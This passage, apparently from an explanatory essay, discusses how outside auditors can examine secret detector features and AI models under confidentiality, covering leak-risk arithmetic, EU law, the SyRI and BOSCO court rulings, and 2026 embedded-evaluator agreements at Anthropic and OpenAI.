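Casper and colleagues base their case on a survey of published techniques, not on a comparison of the same audit at different levels of access. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and therefore has an interest in fuller access. But the experiments on PDF detectors support their case, because the attack that needed the feature list defeated detectors that had withstood the attack made without it.

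*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access, because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. This is compatible with the argument for deeper access. An auditor who only reads source code may be reading a version the company does not run, and queries to the live system can help expose the difference.

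### Keeping the definitions from leaking

Developers worry that an auditor could leak trade secrets or information that helps criminals. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. A developer can give auditors a remote interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights, or have them work in a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They model the legal safeguards on financial auditing, which uses confidentiality clauses, formal training and rules against conflicts of interest.

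They argue that these measures could reduce the risk from auditors to roughly the risk that a developer already accepts from its own employees. A few more people add less risk when many already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows a feature list has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. If 50 employees know the list, the chance of a leak is 39.5 per cent, and five auditors raise it to 42.5 per cent. At a small company where only five employees know the list, the same five auditors raise the chance from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent.

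Feature definitions are also harder to contain than weights. Nobody can memorise millions of weights, so keeping them on the developer's servers protects them fairly well, but an auditor who reads in a secure room that a detector counts the string "/Font" could easily remember it afterwards. An owner of hand-written features therefore has to depend more on contracts and on choosing trustworthy people.

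Casper and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real system. A detector's owner could supply an imitation with invented features. The auditor would write an attack program and learn only how many files got past the real detector. This would protect the definitions well, but the auditor could not design an attack around them, which is the main reason for showing them to an auditor.

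Evaluators have their own safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, describes its rules in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR marks documents and message channels with one of six confidentiality levels, and has new staff practice handling sensitive questions in mock interviews. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output.

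### What European law provides

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) lets outsiders examine some privately owned systems. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 allows regulators to demand data and an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of a company's algorithms. It also lets approved outside researchers obtain data to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, and platforms' measures against them.

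A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform is established sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which Article 40(5) allows on only two grounds. The platform may say that it does not have the data, or that access would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide data sufficient for the research. The coordinator then decides, so a platform can object on security grounds but cannot refuse the request on its own authority.

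The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the technical conditions for sharing data. It took effect on 29 October 2025, and researchers can now request data on how a platform's recommendation systems and other algorithms work, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). UKE, Poland's communications regulator, says in *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025) that researchers must belong to independent scientific institutions and have no commercial ties. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, adds in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that the data must be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate to the research.

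A researcher could use this procedure to study how a large marketplace detects fraudulent sellers, if the coordinator accepted the link to a systemic risk. Article 40 does not mention feature definitions, so the researcher would have to show that the project needed them and that examples or test results would not be enough. Most antivirus companies and banks are outside these rules, because they do not run a platform or search engine of that size.

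Under Article 42 of the Act, a platform can remove confidential information, or details that would weaken its security, from the public version of an audit report. But it must send the complete report to the regulators and explain what it removed.

The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with robustness more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including "model evasion". Regulators can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and if tests based on the available data and documents have proved insufficient. Article 78 then requires them to protect trade secrets, including the code. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and many detectors will fall outside them when they do. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial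 fraud, and it does not include ordinary malware or phishing filters. It does cover systems that public authorities use to decide on welfare benefits, so a program that flags benefit claims for investigation could qualify, depending on how the authority uses it.

### Two rulings on secret government software

Courts have considered the argument for secrecy in cases about government software, where the people assessed by a program have rights against its owner. The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to combine personal data and identify people who might be committing tax or benefits fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that the social affairs ministry decided in 2017 to keep the risk models secret. In 2018 the political party D66 drafted a motion to publish the algorithms or at least have them audited. Tamara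 van Ark, the state secretary responsible, advised against it, warning that offenders could adapt their behaviour if they knew the models. D66 never put the motion to a vote.

Van Ark's warning is the same security argument that owners of malware detectors make. It would have been a reason not to publish the models, but a confidential audit would not have shown them to offenders. AlgorithmWatch also points out that many of the factors were already known or easy to guess. One sign it discusses is low water use, which can also result from a frugal life or a broken meter. Someone wrongly flagged for low water use would need to know it was an indicator to explain it.

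In February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government had refused to explain in any useful detail how SyRI inferred possible fraud. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court was not persuaded that the government had to hide how the risk model worked. The government stopped using SyRI and, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, did not appeal.

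The ruling does not ban secret features in general. A summary on the law blog Rechtenadvies (2020) suggests that the legislation failed because it provided neither insight into the indicators and the model nor other legal safeguards to compensate. By that reading, a government might lawfully keep a model secret if, for example, an independent body could examine it. The case also gives no evidence on whether publication would have helped cheats, because the court ended SyRI without its risk model becoming public.

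Spain's Supreme Court went further in 2025 and required disclosure, though of a different kind of program. BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify for an electricity discount as "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumers. According to *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*, the foundation Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's source code. Spain's transparency authority, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, only partly upheld Civio's complaint in 2019, and an appeal court agreed that releasing the code would harm intellectual property. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, the Supreme Court weighed the competing interests and found that the code should be released. A later law article, *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), interprets the judgment to mean that neither intellectual property nor national security can serve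 as a standard excuse for opacity.

| | SyRI | BOSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find possible tax and benefits fraud | To check who qualifies for an electricity discount |
| What the government withheld | Risk indicators and risk model | Source code |
| Main reason | Offenders could adapt | Intellectual property |
| Outcome | Court struck down the legislation, and SyRI ended | Court ordered release of the code |

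The BOSCO ruling is weak evidence about detectors that criminals try to evade. Someone who reads BOSCO's code learns the requirements for the discount, which every applicant is entitled to know, and anyone who then meets them has qualified. But someone who learns a fraud detector's indicators might change them and continue the fraud. The ruling is better evidence on trade secrecy, because it shows that a public body's intellectual property claim can lose to the public's right to information. It doesn't give outsiders a similar right to a private company's code.

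### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most detailed recent terms for confidential access come from companies that develop AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These "embedded" evaluators study the risks of AI models, not malware detectors, but the companies face a similar conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead offers evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

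The companies and evaluators disagreed most about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. To prevent leaks, the parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. One of Reuters' sources said that the information a company most wants to protect may be what outsiders need to judge a risk, a problem these precautions do not solve.

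Anthropic announced its terms with METR ten days later. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture. It cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, conduct narrower investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

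OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November and said they would receive resources such as source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needed (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Transluce, a nonprofit research group and one of the four, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends for six weeks, and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

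Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months, also works under restrictions. OpenAI can withhold information from it on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

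An owner of a secret feature list could copy some of these terms, but the exclusions need particular care because the same exclusion may matter much more for one kind of system than for another. METR can study how an AI model behaves without knowing its architecture, but an auditor who saw everything about a fraud detector except its feature definitions would be missing much of what determines its robustness.

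### What an unseen audit can tell the public

Members of the public who cannot see the evidence can still ask how likely the auditor was to find a fault and to be able to report it. Suppose half of all detectors are robust and half are fragile. An auditor always gives a robust detector a good report, but also gives one to 20 per cent of fragile detectors by mistake. A good report then raises the chance that a detector is robust from 50 to 83 per cent:

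0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

Now suppose the owner can block publication, hires three such auditors whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one good report if it gets any. A fragile detector will receive at least one good report 1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent of the time, so the published report raises the chance that the detector is robust to only 67 per cent. The auditors are as competent as before, and the report may be identical. Readers therefore need to know whether the owner could have suppressed a bad report and how many audits it commissioned.

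Narrow access has a similar effect. If the auditor could not see the definitions and so approved 60 per cent of fragile detectors instead of 20 per cent, a single good report would raise the chance that the detector was robust to only 62.5 per cent. This is why Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, and warn that a poor audit can create unwarranted trust.

Auditors can disclose a good deal about their work without revealing secrets. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four AI companies, that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except where the report said so. Readers cannot verify that statement, but it is specific enough to damage METR's reputation if it proves false. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR acknowledged that Anthropic's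 report relied heavily on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

For a malware detector, an auditor could state whether they saw every feature definition, whether the code matched the version in use, and how many working malicious files evaded detection and under what attack budget. These findings would give customers much more information than the word "robust" without revealing to criminals what the detector measures. They would be especially informative if a second auditor, whom the owner did not choose, obtained similar results.

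Money can also affect an auditor's willingness to report faults. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company that already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Such a tie gives readers who cannot check the evidence more reason to discount a favourable finding, though it does not show that the finding is wrong.

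Even a competent, independent auditor cannot restore reproducibility, because other researchers still cannot repeat the analysis, correct the auditor's mistakes or use the features in their own work. The outsiders who unmasked Elliptic's data built on one another's work over several years, and an auditor with a fixed contract might not have thought to look for the same leak. An audit also covers only the version the auditor saw. Retraining soon makes findings about the exact weights out of date, although findings about the extractor remain useful until the owner changes the features.
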